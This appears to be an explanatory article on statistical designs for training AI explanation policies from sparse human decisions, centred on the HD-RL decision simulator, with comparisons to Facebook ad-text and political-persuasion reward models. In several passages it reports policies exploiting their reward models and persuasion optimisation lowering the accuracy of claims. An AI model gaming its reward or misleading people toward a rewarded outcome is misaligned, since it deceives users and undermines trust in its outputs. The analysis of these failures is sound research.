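where *s* is the person's skill, *b* is the difficulty of the case, *d* is how sharply the case separates skilled people from unskilled ones, and *c* is the chance of a lucky guess. The model can compare someone who got six hard posts right with someone who got six easy ones right. With two buttons, *c* would normally be 0.5, but Shu and colleagues' volunteers were right about only 41% of AI texts, which a model with a floor of 50% can't reproduce. Without *c* and *d*, the formula is close to the mixed-effects model those researchers used. Their adjusted accuracies differed from the raw ones by at most 0.2 points for every policy and type of text, as one would expect when everyone judges posts from the same pool.

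Adjustment can also do harm if the explanation can affect the covariate. *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* (2024) points out that data collected during an experiment often predict the outcome better than earlier data, so researchers may want to adjust for them. However, if a good explanation works by making people read more slowly, a simple adjustment for reading time will subtract part of its benefit.

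The choice of formula also matters. Zhang and colleagues report that when ByteDance estimated a single θ from everyone at once, standard errors more than tripled in about 0.1% of its experiments. Estimating θ separately for each group avoids this. With many covariates, the adjustment can also fit chance patterns in the data and make the result look more precise than it is. Pankratev and Arora guard against this with *cross-fitting*, which predicts each outcome using a model fitted without that outcome.

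### Choosing cases on which an explanation can matter

Some posts are so obvious that everybody judges them correctly, and no explanation can raise accuracy on them. Suppose a policy's explanations raise accuracy by 10 points on 40% of posts and make no difference on the rest. The average gap over all posts is 4 points, which takes about 2,400 decisions per policy to detect. Using only the 40% of posts where explanations help cuts this to 370, a much larger reduction than any of the adjustments above can achieve.

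The developer has to find those posts first, and a few decisions on each will not identify them. In Shu and colleagues' held-out data, the share of people pressing a given button differed by 25 points on average between two explanations of the same text. With four decisions per explanation, people tossing coins would produce an average difference of 27 points, so a developer who kept the texts with the largest differences would mostly be keeping differences due to chance. It is safer to choose cases by a rule fixed in advance, such as keeping those that people get right 35% to 65% of the time without explanations, if there is enough data to estimate that rate.

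Selecting posts changes what the study measures. A 10-point gap on the chosen posts may be only 4 points in actual use, or less if the explanations confuse people about posts they would otherwise have judged correctly. Testing a random sample of the excluded posts can reveal this.

Choosing cases only for their room for improvement can also reward the wrong explanations. AI-written texts have the most room, and in Shu and colleagues' first round of data, people judged 65.3% of them correctly when the explanation pointed towards AI authorship and 37.3% when it pointed towards a human. A developer who tested only on these texts would end up with a policy that calls everything AI-written, so the cases also need a balance of AI-written and human-written texts.

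Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, propose a way to concentrate on informative cases while still accounting for the rest. They wanted to measure how easily people could follow simple explanations of a neural network's predictions. Such explanations have content only near the network's decision boundary, where a small change to the input can change the prediction. A computer can calculate what share of cases lies near the boundary and give all the others a fixed score, so people need to judge only the cases near it. The overall score is a weighted average over all cases. This works because the excluded cases' score is set by definition. For posts and cues, a developer would have to estimate that score from real decisions.

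### Asking for a probability

Asking recipients for a probability instead of a button press records how sure they are. With a button, someone who thinks a post is 51% likely to be AI-written gives the same answer as someone who is certain it is.

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula that gives people a reason to report what they really believe, because honest reports earn the most on average. The Brier score, for example, deducts the squared difference between the reported probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. A recipient who believes a post is 70% likely to be AI-written expects to lose 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by reporting 70%, and 0.30 by reporting 100%. If the website instead paid people in proportion to the probability they gave the correct answer, this person would do best by reporting 100%, and the report would no longer show how confident they were.

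The sample-size formula from the previous section shows the potential saving. Suppose an explanation raises the average probability that people give to the correct answer by 5 points, and these reports have a standard deviation of 0.2. The number of people per group is

7.85 × (0.2² + 0.2²) / 0.05² ≈ 250.

Detecting a rise in correct button presses from 55% to 60% takes 1,530 people per group. Detecting a rise of the same size in the probability people give to the correct answer takes a sixth as many, because the variance is 0.04 instead of about 0.25. The advantage shrinks if people favour extreme answers. If the standard deviation is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the study needs about 1,000 people per group.

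This comparison assumes that average belief moves by as many points as accuracy, which would be true if people who report 60% pressed the corresponding button 60% of the time. But most people presumably press the button they think is more likely to be right. If they do, and their reports follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, then an increase in correct decisions from 55% to 60% corresponds to an increase in the average report from 52.5% to 55.1%, or only 2.6 points. Detecting that change takes about 960 people per group, so measuring belief reduces the required sample size by a factor of 1.6 rather than six, which is still better than most of the adjustments above.

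A more basic objection is that beliefs can change without changing any decision. An explanation that raises someone's confidence in the correct answer from 70% to 90% earns credit even though the person would have pressed the same button anyway. One that raises it from 49% to 51% corrects a mistake but earns almost nothing. Whether this is a flaw depends on the use. A moderator who deletes posts only when at least 90% sure acts differently at 70% and at 90%. The Brier score is proportional to the average loss from the decisions a belief would lead to across all such thresholds. If only one threshold matters, the developer should check that the explanations that improve the probabilities also improve the decisions.

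### Measuring response time

Response time is also a finer measure than whether an answer is right or wrong, and Lage and colleagues tried to minimise it directly. They trained hundreds of decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions) that predicted about equally well, then searched for the one people could follow fastest. Participants saw a tree and a set of facts, such as the features of a mushroom, and worked out what the tree would predict. After each round, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate response times for the untested trees from their similarity to the tested ones. They then tested a tree that looked promising or whose estimate was uncertain.

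The researchers ran a pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each tree to a different group. The 33 people who used one tree took 31.6 seconds per question on average, and the 24 who used the other took 30.9, with standard errors of 3.0 and 2.3 seconds. The first tree had the lower median, though, at 26.9 seconds compared with 30.3. At this level of noise, detecting a difference of 3 seconds would require about 370 people per tree. Even with groups as small as the pilot's, a full search would have cost about $1,000, so the researchers gave up on this design.

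Instead they recruited machine learning students and postdocs who stayed for the whole search, seven for a dataset about incomes and nine for one about mushrooms. Each person answered eight questions about each of ten trees. Using the same people and the same cases throughout reduced the variance considerably, and average times fell as the search went on. But none of the differences between trees was statistically significant, and participants had had more practice by the time they saw the later trees. To check the effect of practice, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person became about 2 seconds faster, a small change compared with the improvement during the search, but a test on one person is weak evidence about how much practice helped the others.

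Response time suited this task because accuracy was already above 85%, so speed was the main thing left to improve. When people have to decide who wrote a post, a quick answer may just be careless. Among the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, the ones that slowed people down led to better decisions when the AI was wrong, so rewarding speed there would have made those decisions worse.

### Correcting a model's predictions with real decisions

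A language model can stand in for a recipient thousands of times at almost no cost, but it may decide differently from a person. When Shu and colleagues had a model make the same decisions as their volunteers, the model was right 76.4% of the time and the volunteers 51.3%.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses such predictions without trusting them. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain how it applies to studies of people. The developer collects real decisions on some cases and the model's predictions on those cases and on many others. The estimate is

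average real outcome − λ × (average prediction on the same cases − average prediction on the other cases).

Suppose people are right in 62% of 400 real decisions, and the model predicts 75% for those decisions and 73% for 10,000 others. The 400 cases were apparently a little easier than usual, so if the predictions get full weight (λ = 1), the estimate becomes 62 − (75 − 73) = 60%. The model overestimates accuracy by about 13 points, but this doesn't matter because it does so for both sets. The developer chooses λ to minimize the variance. If the predictions are useless, λ will be close to zero and the estimate will be close to the ordinary average.

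This is CUPED with a language model's prediction as the covariate, so the same limit applies. With a very large number of predictions, the study needs 1 − *r*² times as many real decisions as it would without them, where *r* is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. In one application that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were as precise as at most 11,275 human decisions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. In another application, with 100 human responses to social surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

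*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to experiments on foreign-policy decisions. In five of six comparisons, the simulated participants reacted to changes in the scenario in the same direction as real groups. Adding their answers to a human sample that overrepresented some kinds of people sometimes improved the estimate. The main simulations used GPT-4o, a fairly old model, and newer ones may predict people better, though they still can't predict the part of each decision that is due to chance.

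The gain for ranking policies is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Much of the variation a model can predict comes from some posts being harder than others, and that variation already cancels when both policies explain the same posts. To reduce the noise further, the model has to predict how a change in the explanation changes the decision. The savings from shared cases, covariates and model predictions therefore overlap, so a developer can't multiply them together.

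The method also requires that the extra cases come from the same population as the cases people judged, and that the model was not trained on the decisions used to correct it. It needs enough real decisions to estimate the correction, and Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with that many would need the model at all.

Skipping the correction is much riskier. In a simulation they cite, a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by about 30% and its 95% confidence interval contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Using a model only to screen candidates before testing them on people is safer but far from reliable. In a comparison they also cite, covering 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

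### Dropping weak explanations early

The methods so far give every explanation the same number of decisions. If one of eight explanations is clearly bad after 50 decisions, showing it to more people is a waste. Choosing which explanation to show each person as results arrive is called a *bandit problem*, after slot machines that pay out at different unknown rates. Finding the best machine in as few plays as possible is called *best-arm identification*.

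A simple procedure collects a few decisions for each explanation, drops the explanations that are clearly worse than the leader, and repeats with the rest. The number of decisions it needs is roughly proportional to the sum of 1/gap² over all the explanations, where the gap is the difference in accuracy from the best one. For the best explanation itself, the gap is its lead over the second best. Suppose recipients are right 65% of the time with the best explanation, 60% with the second best, 55% with two others and 45% with the remaining four. The sum is 400 + 400 + 2 × 100 + 4 × 25 = 1,100. If all eight explanations got as many decisions as it takes to separate the top two, the corresponding figure would be 8 × 400 = 3,200, so dropping the worse ones early saves about two thirds of the decisions. If the other seven explanations are all at 55%, as in an earlier example, both figures are 800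 and dropping explanations early saves nothing.

*Thompson sampling* is less abrupt. It shows each explanation with a probability equal to the current chance that it is the best. *AXIS* (Williams, Kim and colleagues, 2016) used it on four maths problems, to choose among explanations that learners wrote for one another. A filter based on length and the writers' own ratings left 9 to 12 explanations per problem. Later learners rated the explanations they saw from 1 to 10, and the system updated its probabilities after each rating. New explanations started with an expected rating of 9.5 so that they would be shown, but two ratings of 5 would lower this to 7.25.

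The researchers decided against rewarding explanations by whether the learner solved the next problem, because that outcome is noisy and depends on much besides the explanation. This was surely the right choice with 150 learners and about ten explanations per problem. They then tested the resulting explanations on 524 new people. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points between the practice problems and the final test for people who got the system's explanations, and by 2.7 points for people who got only the answers. Explanations that the filter had rejected brought no benefit. The experiment shows that filtering and sampling together found useful explanations, but not how much the sampling contributed.

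Adaptive sampling can't make up for a lack of data. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that used Thompson sampling to choose help for students on 2,923 questions. This adaptive method did only slightly better than choosing at random, probably because each piece of help averaged 6.5 observations.

Schmucker and colleagues had far more data. Their tutoring website shows students a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or some other help after a wrong answer. They chose the help at random for several months, until they had at least 100 observations for each of about 43,000 pieces of help, and then picked the best for each question. The table shows their results for biology. The number of students is calculated from the gap and the variance, and is probably too low, because noise tends to exaggerate the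 gap between the best and worst of several averages.

| Outcome | Average gap between best and worst help | Variance | Students needed per piece of help | Questions with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt correct | 0.230 | 0.221 | 66 | 83.2% |
| Estimated ability at the end | 0.302 | 3.621 | 620 | 13.3% |
| Session completed | 0.042 | 0.084 | 750 | 9.6% |

Help has a large effect on a student's next answer and a small effect on anything later. This is encouraging for decision rewards, which also score the decision immediately after an explanation. When the data were too noisy to optimise a mixture of ability and second attempts, Schmucker and colleagues chose the help that was best for second attempts alone, which usually improved the other outcomes too. In a live test with more than 166,000 sessions, their choices raised accuracy on second attempts by 4 to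 10 points, depending on the course. Tailoring help to individual students added a significant benefit for only a handful of the roughly 7,500 pieces of help they examined, so ranking explanations by their average effect may lose little.

They plan to use adaptive sampling in future, but warn that it can produce more false discoveries than ordinary randomised experiments, because an explanation that scores low early on by chance doesn't get the further decisions that would tend to raise its score. Suppose recipients are right 50% of the time with every explanation. Each explanation gets four decisions, and four more only if at least two of the first four were correct. The explanations that drop out average 20%, and those that survive average 57%. The average over all explanations is 45%, although nothing is wrong with any individual decision.

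A developer who only wants a good explanation can accept this bias. One who wants to know how good the explanation is can record the system's probability of showing each explanation and give more weight to decisions that were unlikely to be collected. This weighting works only if no probability falls to zero. Alternatively, the developer can test the winning explanation in a new randomised experiment, as in AXIS.

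Even together, these methods don't make it practical to score every explanation that training produces. One pass of Shu and colleagues' training would need about 3 million decisions. If asking for probabilities cut that number by a factor of 1.6, and dropping weak explanations early cut it by a factor of 3, about 700,000 decisions would remain, and collecting them through their website would take 11 years.

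## Pooling sparse decisions in a model that predicts what people decide

The methods above measure each explanation separately, but explanations of different posts have a lot in common. If a cue about "carefully balanced" phrasing makes people press "AI-written" under a post about chip design, it will probably do the same under a post about job hunting. A developer can collect a few decisions on each of several thousand explanations, fit one decision simulator to all the decisions, and use its predicted probability of a correct decision as the reward. The simulator can then score any number of explanations that no recipient has seen.

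Suppose 500 explanations mention balanced phrasing and each has four decisions. The share of people who press "AI-written" has a standard error of about 25 percentage points for any one explanation, but only about 1 point across all 500. Pooling greatly reduces noise, but it introduces some bias because the pooled figure describes what the 500 explanations have in common. If one of them has an unusually confusing example, a simulator that has learned only the common pattern will consistently score it too highly.

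### The data and the simulator

Shu and colleagues call their version of this method HD-RL. They split 4,520 posts, half written by people and half by an AI, into 2,712 for the simulator, 1,130 for training the explanation policy and 678 for the final test. Three commercial language models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, each wrote a list of cues for every simulator post. For each post, the researchers kept the two lists that differed most in meaning, which gave them about 5,400 post-list pairs.

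Over four months, 2,452 unpaid volunteers made 21,263 decisions on the research website. The average volunteer made 8.7, and 5% made more than 25. The site prioritized the pairings with the fewest decisions so far, which spread the decisions thinly, at about 3.9 per pairing. The volunteers' overall accuracy was 51.3% and hardly depended on which model had written the list, but the choice of model did affect which button they pressed. With GPT's lists, people correctly identified 66% of human posts and 37% of AI posts. With Gemini's, they identified 56% and 47%, so they pressed "Human-written" about 10 percentage points less often.

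A large model fitted to so few decisions might memorise them. The researchers therefore used Qwen 3.6, an open language model with 27 billion parameters, without changing its weights, and trained only five small neural networks on the human decisions. Qwen takes in a post and a list of cues, and its last layer produces 5,120 numbers that summarise them. Each small network converts these numbers into a probability that a recipient will press "AI-written", and the simulator averages the five probabilities. The networks start from different random values and see the data in different orders, so averaging cancels some of their individual errors.

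The fitting procedure treats each decision as a separate example. If three of four people pressed "AI-written" for some pairing, it trains the networks on three examples of that answer and one of the other. It does not take 75% as the known rate for that pairing, which would give far too much weight to four button presses.

### Training on predicted decisions

The explanation policy also started as Qwen 3.6. In each of three passes over the 1,130 training posts, it wrote eight lists per post, and the simulator scored them. This produced about 27,000 lists, and no human recipient had to judge any of them. The reward was the logarithm of the predicted probability of a correct decision, minus small penalties for long lists and for drifting from the original model's writing.

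The logarithm heavily penalizes very misleading explanations. Raising predicted accuracy from 20% to 30% increases the reward by 0.41, while raising it from 70% to 80% adds only 0.13. Shu and colleagues point out that the logarithm doesn't change the order of explanations for a given post, which is true once the answer is known. But the policy writes its list without seeing the answer, so the logarithm can change which list has the higher expected reward.

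Suppose a post is 60% likely to be AI-written, given what the policy can detect. Cues that lean strongly towards an AI lead to 80% correct decisions if an AI wrote the post and 20% if a person did, which averages 56%, compared with 50% for neutral cues. But the average log reward is lower for the leaning cues, at −0.78, than for the neutral ones, at −0.69. With these numbers, leaning earns a higher log reward only if the probability of AI authorship is at least 66%. This might make the policy usefully cautious or might reduce its accuracy somewhat. The paper lists the choice of reward as a limitation and recommends comparing the two.

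### What people decided with the new explanations

The final experiment tested seven conditions on the 678 reserved posts, with 1,277 new volunteers who made 14,789 decisions. One condition used HD-RL, and three used policies trained with other rewards. The first of these three was trained with the same method as HD-RL, but Qwen simulated the same number of decisions in place of the volunteers. The second was rewarded when its own judgement of the post was correct. The third was trained with a reward model based on people's preference ratings. Two more conditions used the untrained model, one with a plain prompt and the other with a prompt that included examples of lists that had helped or misled people. In the last condition, people saw only the post.

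| Condition | People | Decisions | Accuracy | On human posts | On AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD-RL | 325 | 3,779 | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Simulated decisions | 350 | 3,758 | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| Model's own judgement | 326 | 3,227 | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Preference ratings | 97 | 1,010 | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Prompt with examples | 38 | 716 | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
| Plain prompt | 60 | 821 | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
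| Text only | 81 | 1,478 | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The 95% confidence interval for HD-RL is 62.2% to 65.3%, well clear of every other condition. The simulated-decision condition is the closest comparison because it differs only in the source of the decisions. Qwen was a poor substitute for a volunteer. With the original lists, it judged 86.5% of human posts and 66.4% of AI posts correctly, so it presumably needed much less help than people do.

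The model trained on its own judgement had the same problem. It learned to identify the author correctly 85.6% of the time, but people who read its explanations were right only 54.7% of the time, so much of what it had learned about the posts did not reach them.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than others because the conditions were not all on the website at the same time. HD-RL, simulated decisions and the model's own judgement probably ran together for much of the experiment, since each has more than 300 people and every other condition has fewer than 100. If so, the 8.6-point gap between HD-RL and simulated decisions is the most trustworthy result. The 9.8-point gap between HD-RL and preference training depends more on assuming that the site's visitors stayed much the same, though only a large change in visitors could explain the whole gap.

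Most of the improvement came on AI posts. Shu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge which kind of author each list suggested. On AI posts, 81.4% of HD-RL's lists pointed towards an AI, compared with fewer than 40% for every other policy. If people were still right as often as in the first round of data, 65.3% of the time when the list pointed towards an AI and 37.3% when it pointed towards a person, HD-RL's mixture of lists would produce an accuracy of

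0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3% = 60.1%.

People's actual accuracy on these posts was 60.7% before statistical adjustment. HD-RL therefore seems to have improved decisions on AI posts mainly by pointing people to the correct answer more often, and little by choosing better cues.

To point people the right way, the policy has to infer who wrote the post and choose cues that suggest the answer. People given a plain verdict that was right 85.6% of the time would have done much better than 63.8% if they had always followed it. They might not have followed it, and the researchers left verdicts out because people tend to anchor on them. But without a condition that gave people a verdict, the experiment can't show whether trained cues are better than a simple recommendation.

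The researchers also tested the method on a second task, in which people read a short speech from the US Congress and decided whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. They collected 11,615 decisions from 2,413 people on 1,200 speeches, trained a policy on another 500 speeches and tested it on 300 more. In the test, 480 people made 4,787 decisions. Their accuracy was 61.7% with HD-RL, 51.2% with the untrained model prompted with examples, and 50.7% with the speech alone. The gain was about as large as in the first task, with roughly half as many training decisions. This experiment had no policy trained on simulated decisions or preferences, so it does not show that the human decisions were necessary.

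### How much signal the simulator recovered

The researchers tested the simulator on a held-out 20% of the posts in its dataset. One measure was *log loss*, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the simulator gave to the button the person pressed. A probability of 80% for that button gives a loss of 0.22, and 20% gives 1.61. Always answering 50% gives 0.69.

The simulator scored 0.57, the same as a forecaster who is always 74% sure which button a person will press and is right 74% of the time. A version given the post but not the explanation scored 0.67, the same as a forecaster who knows only that volunteers press "Human-written" about 60% of the time. So the post alone hardly helped the simulator predict what people would press, while the explanation helped quite a lot.

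Training depends more on whether the simulator can rank two explanations of the same post. It agreed with the observed ranking in 64.1% of the held-out pairs, counting ties as half. The observed ranking is a noisy guide to which explanation is better, and this limits the score that even a perfect simulator could get. With four decisions per explanation and a true gap of 10 points, as in the earlier example, the better explanation comes out ahead only about 61% of the time, so a simulator that always chose it would score about 61%. With 100 decisions per explanation, it would score about 92%.

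| True accuracy gap in every pair | Best possible score with four decisions each |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 55% |
| 10 points | 61% |
| 20 points | 71% |

Even a perfect simulator would need true gaps of about 13 points to score 64.1%. So either the simulator is close to the best possible score, or the true gaps are larger than 13 points. With roughly 540 pairs in the test, the 64.1% score has a standard error of about 2 points.

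The simulator's score rose from 64.1% to 72.4% on pairs whose observed accuracies differed by at least 25 points. Much of this rise comes from excluding ties, which would by itself raise the score to about 69%. With four decisions per explanation, any two explanations that are not tied differ by at least 25 points, and about a quarter of pairs would be tied.

The button shares for two explanations of a post differed by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.27 for coin tosses. This is weak evidence that there was hardly any signal to find, because the 0.27 applies only to exactly four decisions per explanation and an even chance of either button. With five decisions each, chance alone would give 0.25. If people pressed one button 74% of the time for both explanations, chance would give 0.23 with four decisions and 0.21 with five.

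The number of decisions may be closer to five for many of the test pairs. The most common difference other than zero was 0.20, which is one decision in five, and the misleading examples in one of the prompts came from lists with an observed accuracy of exactly 20%. The average difference is also not very sensitive to true gaps. If every pair had a true gap of 10 points, the average would rise by only about 0.01, because chance differences are much larger.

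The simulator's predicted differences missed the observed ones by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.25 for always predicting no difference. With five decisions per explanation and a typical split of 74% to 26%, even a perfect simulator would miss by 0.21 on average. These assumptions also fit the log loss, and they imply that two explanations of the same post typically differ by about 12 points. If these assumptions hold, the simulator captured nearly all the signal that such a small test could detect.

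A log loss of 0.57 implies that the probability of pressing "Human-written" varies by about 22 points either way across pairings. If two explanations of one post were as different as two explanations of different posts, the average observed difference would be about a third, but it is about a quarter. The two explanations of a post must therefore usually lean the same way. It is hard to see why a network that reads only the post could not learn to predict at least part of that shared lean.

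### The simulator's error after training

A simulator that ranks ordinary explanations well can still be wrong about explanations written to score well on it. Shu and colleagues ran their simulator on four policies from the final experiment and compared its predictions with what people decided:

| Policy trained on | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD-RL's simulator | 71.2% | 63.7% | +7.5 points |
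| Simulated decisions | 55.1% | 55.1% | 0 |
| Model's own judgement | 48.4% | 54.7% | −6.3 points |
| Preference ratings | 51.4% | 54.3% | −2.9 points |

The simulator overestimated only the policy that had trained against it. It correctly ranked that policy first, but predicted leads of 16 to 23 points over the other three policies, when the actual leads were about 9 points each. The paper reports an average error of 4.5 points across the four policies and two types of post, and concludes that the simulator tracks people closely. That average understates the error for the policy the developer would want to deploy, which was 7.5 points.

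This is another case of a lucky winner. A predicted score is the true recipient accuracy plus an error, and training favours explanations for which the sum is high. Suppose the true accuracies of a policy's explanations for one post have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5. If the two are unrelated, the real share of any predicted advantage is

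6² / (6² + 5²) = 59%.

The best-scoring of eight explanations would then have a predicted advantage of about 11 points over the average and a true advantage of about 6.5.

The actual figures are similar. People were right 51.2% of the time with lists from the untrained model. If the simulator would have scored those lists about correctly, it predicted a gain of 20 points from training, and people's actual gain of 12.5 points was a little over 60% of that.

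Some of the simulator's errors began as noise in the 21,263 decisions, but they become systematic once the simulator is no longer updated. If it scores a certain phrase too highly, it does so every time the policy uses that phrase, and scoring more explanations doesn't help. The simulator had also learned only from lists by GPT, Claude and Gemini, so it had to extrapolate as the policy's writing changed. A developer can show the new policy's lists to people, add their decisions to the data, refit the simulator and train the policy again. The test of HD-RL included only one round of this process.

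### Many explanations or many decisions

With a fixed number of decisions, a developer has to choose between covering many explanations thinly and measuring a few of them well. The design effect introduced earlier for people who make many decisions also applies here, with the explanation taking the place of the person. Suppose each explanation has some peculiarity that shifts its accuracy by about 10 points either way and that the simulator's features miss. Decisions on the same explanation share this shift, so their correlation is about 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. For learning what explanations have in common, 21,263 decisions are then worth:

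| Decisions per explanation | Explanations covered | Equivalent independent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,263 | 21,300 |
| 4 | 5,300 | 19,000 |
| 20 | 1,060 | 12,100 |
| 370 | 57 | 1,350 |

Shu and colleagues would have lost most of the information if they had concentrated the decisions on few enough explanations to measure a 10-point gap between individual ones, but spreading the decisions even more thinly than they did would have gained them little. New explanations also cost almost nothing to generate, so there is little reason to reuse a small set.

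Studies of other kinds of human judgement mostly agree. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) measured how often a repeated study would rank systems in the same order. Rating each of *n* documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used datasets in which several people had labelled the emotion in the same piece of conversation. Spreading a fixed number of labels evenly over the items predicted a whole panel's labels better than concentrating them on fewer items. This held in all 15 combinations of simulation settings, and significantly so in 14. A second extra label on the same item still helped, but less than half as much as the first.

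The answer can change when the ratings serve to test a model. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that the best way to divide a budget of 2,500 ratings between items and ratings per item depends on the measure. More items help most if the measure only counts which model wins on each item, but as many as 100 ratings per item can be worthwhile if it depends on the size of the error on each item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for raters' habits across items raises the worthwhile number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

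In the simulator's ranking test, Shu and colleagues' held-out posts had roughly 4,250 decisions. Putting all of them on a tenth of the posts would have given each explanation about 39 decisions and raised the ceiling for 10-point gaps from 61% to about 81%, but it would also have tripled the standard error to about 5 points. The two designs distinguish a perfect simulator from a useless one about equally well, but the concentrated design makes it much easier to see how far an imperfect simulator is from perfect.

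A test should also resemble how the developer will use the simulator. HD-RL compared eight explanations per post in training but only two in its test. In simulations with artificial preference data, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) varied the number of responses per prompt while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With more responses, the test better predicted how well a reward model would pick the best of many candidates, though the added benefit soon shrank. More responses did not clearly improve the test's predictions of reinforcement learning results.

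### Ad texts trained on clicks

Meta has used the same basic method with much more data. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. The outcome is whether a Facebook user clicks on the ad. The statistical problem is similar, but clicking isn't a right or wrong decision, so this reward measures influence instead of good decisions.

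Advertisers had long been able to submit several hand-written texts for one ad while keeping the image, target audience and everything else the same. The researchers recorded which text in each pair had the higher click rate. They kept only texts that had been shown at least 2,000 times, which left about 7 million pairs for training the reward model. A model trained on these pairs ranked similar texts better than one that predicted click rates directly.

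On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with the higher click rate only about 57% of the time. This test is also noisy. If the true click rates are 3.1% and 3.3% and each text gets 2,000 views, the better text will have the higher observed rate only about 64% of the time. A conventional significance test would need about 120,000 views of each. Many of the texts presumably had more than the minimum number of views, so it is hard to say how close 57% is to the highest achievable score. The data may also be biased, because the tool that collected it automatically optimised which text to show, so the competing texts may not have reached comparable users.

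The weak reward model was still useful. In a ten-week experiment with 34,849 advertisers, half got the model trained on clicks and half got a version trained only to imitate good examples. The click rate was 6.7% higher with the click-trained model, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1% (*p* = 0.03). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Advertisers with the click-trained model also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, which suggests they liked the text it offered. Advertisers could reject or edit any of the text, so the result reflects their choices as well as the model's writing.

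Jiang and colleagues also saw the policy exploit the reward model. Predicted scores kept rising during training, but the texts eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. To decide when to stop, they used a small number of human preference ratings and a second reward model trained on different data. A developer of explanations could likewise set aside some decisions to train a second simulator. The second simulator would expose errors that come from noise in the first one's data, but could miss errors that both share, for instance because they use the same features.

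The dataset contained about 5.5 million texts with at least 2,000 views each. That is at least 11 billion views, about half a million times the number of decisions behind HD-RL. Even with this much data, the researchers trained on clicks rather than purchases. Advertisers care more about purchases, but purchases are so much rarer that the researchers considered them too noisy.

### A reward model for persuasion

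Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a reward model on changes in people's opinions. British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a language model that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. Each conversation therefore gave the researchers a finer measure than one right-or-wrong decision, and they could adjust for the person's initial rating.

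The reward model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 conversations. The researchers cut each conversation off after every turn and trained the model to predict the conversation's final persuasive effect from the turns so far. They also trained it to predict the person's next message, whether the person would mark the last reply as compelling, and how the person would rate the conversation. They added these tasks to keep the model from fitting noise in the main outcome.

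This study used its reward model to select replies, whereas the other two trained a policy against theirs. At each turn, a language model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the person saw the one with the highest predicted effect. With Meta's open Llama models, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. With commercial models, the increase was only 0.63 points, from a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were too similar to one another for selection to help much. A developer of explanations would face the same limit if a policy wrote eight nearly identical lists of cues.

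Hackenburg and colleagues also tried a simpler use of the same first round of conversations. They trained the Llama models to imitate the quarter with the largest opinion changes, after adjusting for each person's initial opinion and background. This raised persuasion by 0.26 points, which was not significantly different from zero. A likely reason is that many of those conversations stood out because of the person or chance rather than unusually good arguments. The comparison with the reward model isn't entirely clean, because imitation changes how a model writes, while the reward model only selects among its replies.

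HD-RL's experiment contains a similar comparison. The prompt with examples gave the untrained model lists for which every observed decision was correct. If people are right about half the time, roughly 3% of lists with five decisions will get a perfect score by luck, which would be more than 150 of the 5,400 pairings. People who saw the resulting explanations were right 53.1% of the time, about 11 percentage points less often than with HD-RL, which learned from all the decisions together.

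The persuasion reward model was not designed to avoid inaccurate claims, and with the Llama models, using it to select the most persuasive replies reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. A decision reward gives a policy less incentive to mislead people because it rewards only correct decisions. But it doesn't check the explanation itself, so a false claim that leads someone to the right answer earns the full reward.

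## What noisy rewards do to reinforcement learning

Shu and colleagues rewarded their policy with a decision simulator's predictions, the usual solution when decisions are scarce. Training produced about 27,000 lists, and they could instead have shown each list to one volunteer and used that person's decision, a 1 or 0, as the reward. This would have taken only about a quarter more decisions than they collected for the simulator, or about five months at their website's rate. Whether a policy can learn from such rewards depends on how the training algorithm handles scores that are almost entirely due to chance.

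### Noise and bias in the policy gradient

Most algorithms for this kind of training descend from REINFORCE, a method from 1992. The policy writes an explanation, the explanation gets a reward, and the algorithm changes the model's weights to make that explanation more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward. In symbols, one explanation contributes

*r* × ∇ log π(*e*, given *x*),

where *r* is the reward and ∇ log π is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log of the explanation's probability fastest. The average of this quantity over everything the policy might write is the *policy gradient*. It points in the direction that increases the policy's expected reward fastest.

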